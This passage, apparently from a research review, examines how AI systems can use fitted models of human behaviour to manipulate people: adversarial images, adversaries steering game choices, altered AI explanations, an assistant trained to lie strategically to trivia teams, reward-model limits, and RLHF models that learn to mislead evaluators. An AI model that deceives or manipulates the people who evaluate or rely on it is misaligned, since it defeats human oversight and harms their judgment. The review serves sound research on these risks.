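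The attack worked about as well on pictures collected from the internet and social media (55%). It also worked at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which suggests that, unlike the 2018 effect, it doesn't depend on a hurried glimpse. Training the robust network took about eight days on four graphics processors, but after that one processor could alter a hundred pictures within five minutes.

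The attacker here had no data on human responses, only a network that happened to resemble human vision more closely. The match was imperfect, since people needed about twice as much change to make errors at the same rate as a separately trained network of the same kind. The amount of robust training also mattered, and the weakest version affected people less than the middle one. An attacker who could not test on people would therefore have had to guess which version to use.

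It is less clear whether the pictures misled anyone. If a change puts enough crab-like features into a picture of a dog, a person who answers "crab" may be describing the new picture correctly. Gaziv and colleagues counted errors against the category of the original photograph. This is the only standard available, but it is less convincing when the changes are more visible. By contrast, a false claim such as "this supplement cures colds" stays false however a persuader phrases it. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can find ways to control what people report, but weaker evidence that it can find ways to mislead them.

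Later work has questioned the link between robustness and human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that a network can resist small changes to pictures and still sort them differently from people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) instead aims to uncover and manipulate variation in what people see, using pictures on the borders between a network's categories.

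### A model fitted to ordinary choices

The fullest version of the attack comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They applied one procedure to three simple games:

1. Record people playing the game normally, with nobody trying to manipulate them.
2. Train a network to predict each player's next choice. This is the evaluator model.
3. Freeze the evaluator model, so that it no longer learns, and train an adversary to steer it.
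4. Let the adversary play against new people.

The evaluator model is a recurrent network, meaning one that keeps an internal state and updates it after every event. At each turn it receives the player's last choice, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen. From the updated state it computes a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network's parameters Θ to minimise

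L(Θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log πₜ(aₜ)

where aₜ is what player n actually did on turn t and πₜ(aₜ) is the probability that the network gave to that choice. The loss is small when the network expected what people did.

The adversary is a second network trained by reinforcement learning, so it tries out moves and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. Its reward depends on how closely the simulated player's choices match the adversary's target behavior. A closed-loop adversary receives the evaluator model's internal state on every turn and can react to the player, while an open-loop adversary receives no information about the player and follows a policy fixed in advance.

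When a closed-loop adversary faces a real person, its evaluator model updates its state after each of the person's choices but makes no choices itself. The adversary reads that state to plan its next move. It therefore has white-box access to the model but learns about the person only from what the person does.

Dezfouli and colleagues considered training the adversary directly on people but rejected the idea because people respond slowly and the training needs too many samples. To pick the best adversary for the first game, they compared 18 configurations at nine points in training, with 2,000 simulated games each time, for a total of 324,000 games. With real players, those games would have cost about $130,000 at the 40 cents each participant received as base pay. For the evaluator model, they used other researchers' published data on the choices of 484 people.

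### Steering a choice between two squares

In the first game, a player chooses between a left and a right square 100 times, and after each choice sees a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each turn, the adversary decides which squares will pay. It tries to make the player choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. Like the prosecutor who must report whatever the investigation finds, the adversary must pay out honestly, so it can manipulate the player only through the timing of the rewards.

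The researchers first tested the method on simulated players whose workings they knew. These players used Q-learning, a standard rule for learning by trial and error, in which the learner estimates each option's value and adjusts the estimate after every reward. The adversary had access only to a network fitted to the choices of 1,000 such players, not to the rule itself. It got the Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time. An earlier attack whose designers knew the rule did about as well, so at least for this simple learner, a model fitted to behaviour was about as useful to the attacker as knowing the rule.

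The adversary reached 70% in a test on 157 new participants, compared with 76.4% against its own evaluator model. Equal allocation of the rewards would suggest 50%, so people shifted by 20 percentage points, about three quarters of the 26.4 points the model had predicted. The researchers suggest that the gap may come from differences between the people who supplied the data and the people in the test. One weakness is that the 50% baseline was assumed rather than measured with a control group that received the same rewards in random order.

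Simulated games show how the adversary did this. It began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, it assigned rewards to the other square, where the player would never find them. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which kept the player there and saved rewards for later. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. With players who tended to switch back and forth, it waited until they had tried the other square and found nothing, then placed a reward there on the next turn, when they were likely to be back on the target. These tactics were not programmed in but found by a search, using a model of how people had played when nobody was manipulating them.

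The researchers also tried each adversary on the other one's target. According to the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, they ran these cross-tests on the fitted models, without live players. The numbers below are percentages of choices that went to the target square.

| Adversary trained against | Model fitted to Q-learners | Model fitted to people | Live people |
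|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% | not tested |
| Model fitted to people | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

When the two adversaries swapped targets, the one trained on Q-learners lost about two thirds of its effect, and the one trained on people lost about four fifths. Psychologists have long used Q-learning to describe how people learn from rewards, so it is a reasonable first guess at how a player will behave. But an attacker who relied on it would apparently have achieved only a small part of the effect possible with the fitted model. The adversary trained on 484 people did work well on 157 others, so much of what it exploited must be common to many people.

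### Errors of attention and misplaced trust

The second game tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. On each of 350 turns, the player must press the space bar for a "go" signal, such as an orange circle, and not press it for a "no-go" signal, such as a blue triangle. Ten percent of the signals are no-go. The adversary could only decide when the no-go signals appeared, not how many there were.

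This adversary was open-loop, so it received no information about how the individual player was doing. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the evaluator model to 770 people who saw the signals in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. Those people made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made with random order. The adversary placed more no-go signals late in the game, when people in the original data had been more likely to make errors. It still spread them out, presumably because seeing many in a row makes a player alert. The effect is modest, but the adversary changed only the order of the signals.

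In the third game, which is about trust, an investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and passes any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the trustee returns as much as it likes. People played the investor. To fit the evaluator model, the researchers had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid random amounts, and found that people generally invested more after a generous repayment. They then trained two adversaries to play the trustee, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make both players' earnings equal.

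The selfish adversary, which played 209 people, earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If a player began by investing very little, it sometimes repaid as much as 75% to encourage them to invest more. The fair adversary, which played 155 people, left a smaller gap between its earnings and the player's than the selfish adversary or the random trustee did. When a player invested 10 units, which became 30, the fair adversary returned about 30%, so both ended the round with roughly 20. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

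This game is the closest of the three to persuasion, since the adversary has to build trust before exploiting it. It also shows that the same evaluator model can serve opposite ends, depending entirely on the goal the researchers set.

### Extrapolation error

An evaluator model learns from games that nobody manipulated, but the adversary uses it to plan manipulated games. For example, if no player in the original data ever won eight times in a row on one square, the network's prediction of what such a player would do next is untested. If the network predicts that the player will stay on that square for the rest of the game, an adversary seeking high scores will find that prediction and build its plan on it, even though real players may get bored and switch squares.

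Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may push the model into situations that ordinary play never reached, where it predicts human behaviour poorly. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem extrapolation error. The quirk in best-of-k selection poses the same danger, and a test on ordinary data can miss both for the same reason.

To reduce the risk, they kept their networks very small. The supplement lists 10 cells for the choice between squares, 8 for the go/no-go game and 3 for the trust game. A small network can't fit the quirks of its data as closely and is less likely to make wild predictions about cases outside that data. They also propose trying the adversary on people, adding the new records to the data, retraining the evaluator model and repeating. They conjecture that this will often converge, but they didn't test it. Each round needs new people, so a persuader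 who works this way still has to do some of the human testing that the model was meant to replace.

The results don't show how large the error was. The 6.4 percentage point gap in the first game may come from extrapolation, from the difference between the two groups of players, or from both. Testing the evaluator model on the choices people made against the adversary would help separate these causes.

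### Altering the explanation of a piece of advice

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied decisions closer to real ones than those in the games, which involve no advice and no claims about the world. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a text was biased or toxic. For each case, an AI system gave a recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature, such as age or education, or each word counted for or against the recommendation. The researchers changed only the scores.

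They first recorded the decisions of between 42 and 80 people per task, each of whom judged 15 cases. Then they trained a small network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. Because an explanation is a list of numbers, they could alter it with the method that attackers use on pictures:

e ← e − η · ∇ₑ [ L_behaviour(e) + λ · L_consistency(e) ]

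e is the explanation and η is the step size. L_behaviour is small when the evaluator model predicts the decision the attacker wants. L_consistency, weighted by λ, penalises scores that add up to the opposite of the AI system's recommendation. The attacker needs no access to the AI system that gives the advice.

In the hostile version, the researchers tried to make people discriminate. In the income task, they wanted participants to say that men earned more than $50,000 and women less. They measured unfairness by comparing how often participants wrongly said yes and wrongly said no for the two groups of people in each task. The two kinds of mistake across four tasks gave eight comparisons with people who saw standard explanations. They report a significant increase in unfairness in three of these, one each in the income, reoffending and bias tasks, and a marginal increase in one, in the toxicity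 task.

The effect is smaller than the paper's conclusion that people are "easily influenced" suggests, but it is real, and it came from small, imperfect models. In the bias task, an evaluator model that predicted only 65% of decisions was enough to produce one of the three significant results. The researchers had also collected some of their training data using explanations with certain scores randomly hidden or exaggerated. This exposed the model to odd explanations before the attack produced any, and probably reduced extrapolation error.

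Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally didn't notice anything wrong. The ratings are only indirect evidence of this, since a person can find an explanation strange and still give it a middling score.

The same technique could help people. The researchers estimated the best answer to each case by combining the AI system's recommendation with people's independent judgements, then altered the explanations to steer people towards it. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

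### When to lie to a team

In the experiments described so far, false acceptance was either hard to define or irrelevant. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) used trivia questions, which have known answers. Seventy-five university students, in 25 teams of three, each team with an AI assistant, answered 25 questions. In each round, students first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question as a team. Each student then divided influence points among the three students and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to those who had answered correctly.

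For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. For the remaining fifteen, it tried to lower the team's score without the students' knowledge. Each round it chose whether to give a correct or an incorrect answer. When it lied, it sided with the student who had been most accurate so far, if that student was wrong. Deciding when to lie was hard because each lie the team discovered reduced the assistant's influence in later rounds.

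To plan this, the assistant needed a model of how trust changes, and the researchers compared two. The first was a cognitive model adapted from psychological research. It represents trust as a random quantity with the distribution

trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s · n_s, 1 + w_f · n_f)

where n_s and n_f are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers seen so far, and the weights w_s and w_f say how strongly each counts. With both weights at 1, an assistant that has been right eight times and wrong twice has an average trust of 9/12, or 75%. The second model was a neural network fitted to how teams had actually divided their points. It took into account the round, who was right in that round and how accurate everyone had been over the last five rounds. When the researchers held out one team at a time and predicted its behaviour, the network did better than the cognitive model.

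The network-based assistant was also the better attacker. The 13 teams that faced it scored significantly lower than teams had in the honest rounds (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the cognitive assistant also scored lower, but this could have been chance (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05). Together with the cross-tests on Q-learners, these results suggest that a persuader does better with a model fitted to people's behaviour than with a simple theory of it.

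The comparison between the two models isn't entirely clean, however, because the cognitive attacker planned to the end of the game, while the network-based one planned only five rounds ahead. They also pursued slightly different goals, because the researchers couldn't use the network to estimate how a team would have done without the assistant. And no team faced an assistant that was wrong equally often but at random times, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the timing of the wrong answers and how much from the wrong answers themselves.

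Under the network-based attack, the students learned to give steadily fewer points to the assistant's answers, but by then they had already lost points because of its lies. They learned because the game revealed the correct answer after every round. Musaffar and colleagues note that their attacker also depends on this feedback to track who has been right, and that real decisions rarely provide it so quickly. Without feedback, the attacker would have a poorer model of the team's trust, but the team would also take longer to discover the lies.

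### From a few moves to whole arguments

The adversaries in these experiments had few moves to choose from. In the game with two squares, the adversary had four options on each turn, since each square could either give a reward or not. The trustee could choose among five levels of repayment, and the trivia assistant could only tell the truth or lie. In Li and Yin's income task, the attacker set seven numbers. With so few moves, a few hundred people playing normally will encounter most of the situations an adversary might create, particularly if the researchers vary the moves at random, as they did in the trust game.

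A persuader who writes text has far more options than a trustee who can only change repayments, and any collection of ordinary arguments leaves most of those options untried. That should make extrapolation error worse, so three quarters of a predicted effect probably won't survive when the predictor is a model of how people respond to arguments. But some of the extra options are also stronger, so a persuader can lose much of the predicted effect and still do better than the trustee. How much is lost depends on how well a model trained on people's reactions to ordinary text predicts their reactions to text that a search has selected.

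## How well models trained on human approval predict human judgment

The reward model is the closest thing AI companies have to a large-scale model of how people react to text. Developers usually fit this network to many thousands of choices between two answers to the same question.

The developer has white-box access to the network but not to the people whose choices it was trained on. How well the network serves as a white-box model of human judgment therefore depends on how often its predictions match people's choices, whether they still match on text unlike its training data, whose choices it predicts, and whether choosing an answer is closely related to believing it.

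### From choices to scores

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every answer a score r, and the probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose A over B. The best-fitting difference between their scores is ln(70/30), or 0.85. If 60 of 100 choose B over C, the best-fitting difference is ln(60/40), or 0.41. A's score is therefore 1.25 higher than C's, so the model predicts that 78% of raters would choose A over C, although nobody has compared those two.

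Real datasets seldom have 100 raters per pair. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the loss that developers minimise, which works one choice at a time:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the network scores answer A 0.8 higher than answer B, it predicts that 69% of raters will choose A. During training, a rater's choice of A adds 0.37 to the loss, while a choice of B adds 1.17 and has more than twice the effect on the scores. Because the network computes its scores from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

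The assumption that differences add up sometimes fails. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models, and finds that giving each model a single score misestimates how often people choose it over its close relatives. It is not yet known whether reward models share this fault. If they do, it would matter to a persuader who uses best-of-k selection on candidates from a single language model.

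The developer then trains a language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

new probability of answer y = old probability of y · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose that before training, the model answers the person who believes that a supplement cures colds with a blunt, correct reply (score 0.4) 60% of the time, a warm reply that agrees with them (score 1.2) 30% of the time, and an irrelevant reply (score 0) 10% of the time. At β = 1, the warm reply rises to 50% and the blunt one falls to 45%. At β = 5, the warm reply reaches 96%. Only 69% of raters would choose it over the blunt one, so with a weak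 penalty the model favors the warm reply much more strongly than raters do.

The formula can also be used to recover the score, because the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one equals the score, up to a scale factor and a constant for each question. Anyone with the language model from both before and after training can therefore estimate what the training rewarded, even without the reward model.

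### Agreement on ordinary answers

The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it as the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred, with half credit for equal scores. Guessing gets 50%. *DualEval* (2026) reports the accuracy of one public and one proprietary reward model on human votes from Arena, leaving out ties:

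| Kind of question | Pairs | Public model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |

Over all 891 pairs, the public model got 62% right and the proprietary one 75%. These scores are closer to white-box access than they sound, because people are not consistent enough for any predictor to get much higher. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their original choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

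How often people agree with themselves limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. If a person chooses A with probability p each time they see a pair, they agree with themselves with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best possible predictor is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If all pairs were equally hard, 68% self-agreement would mean p = 0.8 and a ceiling of 80%. If some pairs were certain and the rest were coin flips, the ceiling would be 68%. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people, and the ceiling for the Arena pairs is probably somewhat higher because the test left out ties. Even so, a model that gets 72% to 74% outside mathematics is probably not far from the best possible accuracy on single votes, while the public model is clearly far below it.

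Different people agree even less often. In the single-author preprint *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) re-analysed a dataset in which several people judged each pair and found that two screened experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. Verdicts could include ties, so this figure isn't directly comparable with accuracy on decisive votes.

If a model's scores and people's impressions are jointly normal, its accuracy equals 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between them and determines the gain from best-of-k selection. An accuracy of 62% therefore corresponds to a ρ of about 0.37, and 75% to about 0.71. From the same twenty candidates, a persuader with the proprietary model would gain nearly twice as much liking as one with the public model, assuming that the persuader wants to be liked and that the candidates resemble the answers in the test.

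Reward models' benchmark scores vary widely from test to test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that top reward models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, until then a popular test, while the best reached only 70.1% on the harder RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, requires a model to find the one right answer among four. The best model they list averaged 84.1% across six subjects.

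These tests mostly measure whether reward models pick the correct answer, but a persuader needs to predict which answer people will pick. A reward model that detects a subtle factual error will score the answer lower, but a reader who misses the error won't. So a more factually accurate reward model can be worse at predicting which false arguments people accept.

### Answers that a search has selected

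Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how reward models hold up under a search for high scores, using a stand-in for people. A large reward model supplied all the labels, smaller reward models learned from them, and the researchers then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly. As the search went on, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and eventually fell. For best-of-k selection, the curve had the form

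true gain = d · (α − γ · d)

where α and γ are constants for each reward model and d measures how far the search has moved from the language model's normal answers. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-k is ln k − (k − 1)/k.) Take α = 1 and γ = 0.25 as an illustration. The best of 20 candidates then gains 0.92, the best of 150 gains 1.00, and the best of a million gains 0.38. Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the true gain.

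Because the experiment used a network in place of people, it measures the transfer gap between two networks. The gap between a network and real readers could well be larger. One remedy is to train several reward models and favour answers that all of them score highly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the models make similar errors.

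*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open reward models with people on a question unlike those in the training data. The models scored more than 7,000 things, people and ideas, from sliced bread to freedom of the press, as answers to what the greatest thing ever is. The human ranking came from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of these items.

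The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.29. A typical model therefore put two randomly chosen items in the same order as people about 65% of the time. Two models agreed with each other about 78% of the time. Among the hundred items that people ranked lowest, the models agreed with people about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. People ranked the universe first, but the models placed it 320th on average, and one ranked "sports bra" first.

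The website's users were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not. But the comparison suggests that a persuader who checks an argument on a second reward model will overestimate how likely it is to work on readers, because reward models resemble one another more than they resemble people.

The researchers also used gradients to search for longer answers with extreme scores, as an attacker with access to the model's weights would. Many of the top-scoring answers were ungrammatical, and emojis were common. A persuader can avoid obvious nonsense by searching only among fluent texts, but this won't remove subtler errors in the scores.

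The 2026 paper by Christian and colleagues suggests where some of these errors come from. Developers usually make a reward model by training an ordinary language model on human choices. The researchers trained reward models on identical choices but started from different language models. Those built on Google's Gemma models favoured words about love and friendship, while those built on Meta's Llama models favoured words about success and ability. The original language models already differed in this way, and the difference persisted through training.

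When the approval data contain little relevant to an answer, its score probably depends heavily on what the original model learned from ordinary text. This may not hurt a persuader, because ordinary text contains a great deal about how people argue and react. But it means more approval data won't automatically produce a better model of people.

The reward model with the highest benchmark score isn't always the best one to train against. Malik and colleagues found that training results can get much worse when the reward model and the language model come from different families.

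### An average rater

A developer usually pools many raters' choices and fits one score to them. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that this treats differences between people as noise around a single true preference. If 60% of choices favour the warm reply about the supplement, it could be that everyone chooses it 60% of the time, or that six people in ten always choose it and the other four never do. The fitted score is the same either way. In the second case, a persuader who knew each reader's group could always send the reply that reader prefers. With only the pooled score, they would send everyone the warm reply, though 40% of readers prefer the other one.

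*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people from 75 countries, as showing that what people want from a language model depends on the person and the context. Different kinds of rater can also disagree within one project. In Jha's data, two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha considers this a minimum, since pairs on which each group agrees internally tend to be easier.

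These disagreements sometimes cancel out. The two groups produced identical rankings of the six language models in the dataset because a ranking averages over thousands of pairs. But a persuader needs a prediction for a single argument, where the disagreements can't average out. Many datasets also can't be used to study these disagreements. PRISM assigned one person to each conversation, and another dataset that Jha examined published only averages.

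Reward models seem to predict human preferences worst where people disagree most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared model scores with human preference ratings on 500 items. The rank correlation for one large reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, was 0.25 overall and 0.11 on the 325 items that people disagreed about most. An ordinary language model with eight billion parameters reached 0.43 and 0.27. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B predicted preferences poorly even though it was good at recognising correct answers, averaging 76.5% on RewardBench 2.

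Pooling different people's judgments is a small drawback for a persuader who sends one message to the public, since the average reader matters most, but a much larger one for a persuader choosing an argument for one particular person. Persuaders are presumably most active on contested topics, where people differ most.

### Liking an argument and believing it

Even a perfect model of approval would help a persuader only if the arguments people approve of also change their minds. Health campaigners have long made a similar assumption when they show people several draft messages, ask how persuasive each one seems, and use the highest-rated one. The meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes, and concluded that the ratings were useful for designing campaigns.

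Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, has shown that a correlation of this kind can't support that conclusion, because it compares people with one another and the campaigner needs to compare messages. One of his invented datasets makes the point. Five people read message A and five others read message B. Suppose that the two numbers for each reader are a rating of the message and agreement with its conclusion afterwards, both out of 100:

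| | Ratings | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 85, 75, 65, 55, 45 |
| Message B | 85, 75, 65, 55, 45 | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 |

Across the ten readers, the correlation between a reader's rating of their message and their agreement with it is 0.94. But message A has the higher average rating, 70 against 65, while message B produces more agreement, also by 70 to 65. A campaigner who chose the higher-rated message would therefore choose the less persuasive one.

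The example shows only that this can happen. *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, a later paper on the same mistake, stresses that whether the two orderings differ in practice is an empirical question, and describes a case where they did. In one study, people who felt more shame also intended to give more to charity, but in another study by the same researcher, charity appeals that aroused more shame did not lead to greater intentions to give.

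In his 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, O'Keefe also found that the message people rated as more persuasive was actually more persuasive 58% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

This limits what a persuader can gain from a reward model trained on approval. Suppose the model identifies the better-liked of two messages 75% of the time, and the better-liked message is more persuasive 58% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model picks the more persuasive message 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 54% of the time. A perfect reward model would get 58%. The review covered campaign messages, whose drafts may differ little in effect. It also used ratings of how persuasive the messages seemed, not how much people liked them. For longer arguments that differ more, the 58% figure could be higher. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust approval as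 a measure of belief change. Some researchers have trained reward models on belief change directly.

### What training on approval did to evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on false acceptance, which is closer to the persuader's goal. The researchers trained small language models against stand-ins for human evaluators, then checked whether real people became easier to fool. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a language model against a reward model.

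One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and one trained on Arena votes. The other task was to write a program, and the reward was whether it passed the two easiest tests that came with the problem. The researchers chose this rule after noticing that evaluators usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's results correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

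Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers about passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. The freelancers could see the passage, the students could run the program, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Each group judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

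| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model from verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model from Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although its correctness barely changed. The 18 to 24 point rise in the right-hand column is close to a measure of exploitability. A few gullible evaluators can't explain the rise, because 71% to 90% of all evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors with the trained model. Less effort doesn't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes for both models on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

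In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the experiment's code and found that the language model had received only the start of each passage. In 86% to 88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models had received none of the passage. When they re-ran the training, the language model learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time and then argue for it.

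A repeat of the Arena version used full passages and a newer language model, which had room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. With the newer model and cut passages, accuracy hardly improved. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the cut passages alone don't explain the original pattern.

The critics re-ran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They say the original researchers replied that the limits were part of the design, and that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. The critics do accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems that learned from users' reactions. The best-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

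The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches language models to mislead, but it weakens the evidence about persuaders less. A model that can't find out the right answer, and whose reward model can't check it, can only optimise how convincing it sounds. That is roughly the position of a persuader who doesn't care whether a claim is true. The evaluators did have the passages, but these were about 5,000 tokens long, perhaps 3,800 words, and someone reading at a normal pace gets through about a fifth of that in three minutes. So the reward model and the hurried evaluators were both judging mainly by how the argument sounded, and arguments that persuaded the reward model apparently persuaded the evaluators too.

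Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, found a related effect without training a model against evaluators. When asked to explain a wrong answer to a question, language models wrote explanations that made the answer more convincing to both people and language-model judges. The models reframed the question, expressed great confidence and selected favourable evidence. So even before anyone optimises them against a particular audience, ordinary language models have some of the skill a persuader needs.

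### Knowledge of evaluators, or a few crude cues

These results could mean that training on approval gives a language model usable information about where evaluators make mistakes. The best evidence comes from the programming task, where the trained model's incorrect programs often passed all three to five tests that evaluators wrote themselves, even though those tests were not used in training. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program got past the evaluator. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading beyond the end of a list.

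In the passage task, training made the model's arguments more convincing to readers without time to check them. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator cited made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing with a wrong answer.

The other possibility is that the models learned only a few crude cues. In the programming task, a rule about two easy tests stood in for human judgment, so the model may have learned little more than how to pass easy tests. Its programs were also harder to read, which may have discouraged evaluators from studying them. But Chandna and colleagues point to a simpler reason the programs were hard to read, which is that a limit on program length may have rewarded dense code. In the passage task, a reward model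 that never received the passage could respond only to the surface of an argument.

Earlier studies that Wen and colleagues cite also found that people tend to approve of assertive, flattering or long answers. In one study, a language model trained against a reward model built from users' upvotes on a question-and-answer site learned to write longer but worse answers. A persuader can discover that confidence and length help without approval data from millions of people.

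Crude cues probably explain most of the results in these experiments, given how little information the stand-ins for human judgment had. These cues were still enough to make evaluators accept wrong answers 18 to 24 percentage points more often, so a persuader can be effective without a white-box model of the reader. But crude cues fail under better checking. A model that has learned to pass easy tests loses its advantage when evaluators write harder ones, and a confident tone matters less to someone with time to read the whole passage. A persuader with detailed knowledge of its readers would look for another weakness to exploit. Wen and colleagues gave everyone on a task the same time limit and didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so their results can't show whether the models relied on crude cues or detailed knowledge of the evaluators.

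## Persuasion trials steered by a predictor of belief change

Ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument changes minds, so a persuader would do better to train an evaluator model on belief change. This requires records of people's views before and after they hear an argument. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, collected tens of thousands of such records and used them to steer language models in live conversations. In 2026, some of the same researchers tested AI persuaders against champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

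### The 2025 trials

The three trials involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with statements of one opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with a model instructed to persuade them toward one side. Afterwards they rated the statements again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

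Participants had to stay for only two turns and earned nothing extra for staying longer, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.94 pp more than the message did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

### Choosing every reply with an evaluator model

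The researchers applied best-of-k selection at every turn of the conversation:

1. They recorded 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, along with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, or 20 in the last trial, and the person received the one that the evaluator model scored highest.

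The 56,283 conversations in step 1, at nine minutes each, take about 8,400 hours. At £12 an hour, the rate the researchers paid readers in their later study, that time alone would cost about £100,000. A political campaign or a large company could afford this, and would have to pay it only once.

The researchers also trained models further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They tested imitation and the evaluator model, separately and together, on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Imitation added 0.26 pp, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The evaluator model added 2.32 pp to a baseline effect of 7.3 pp, an increase of about a third. The evaluator also made the small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far larger.

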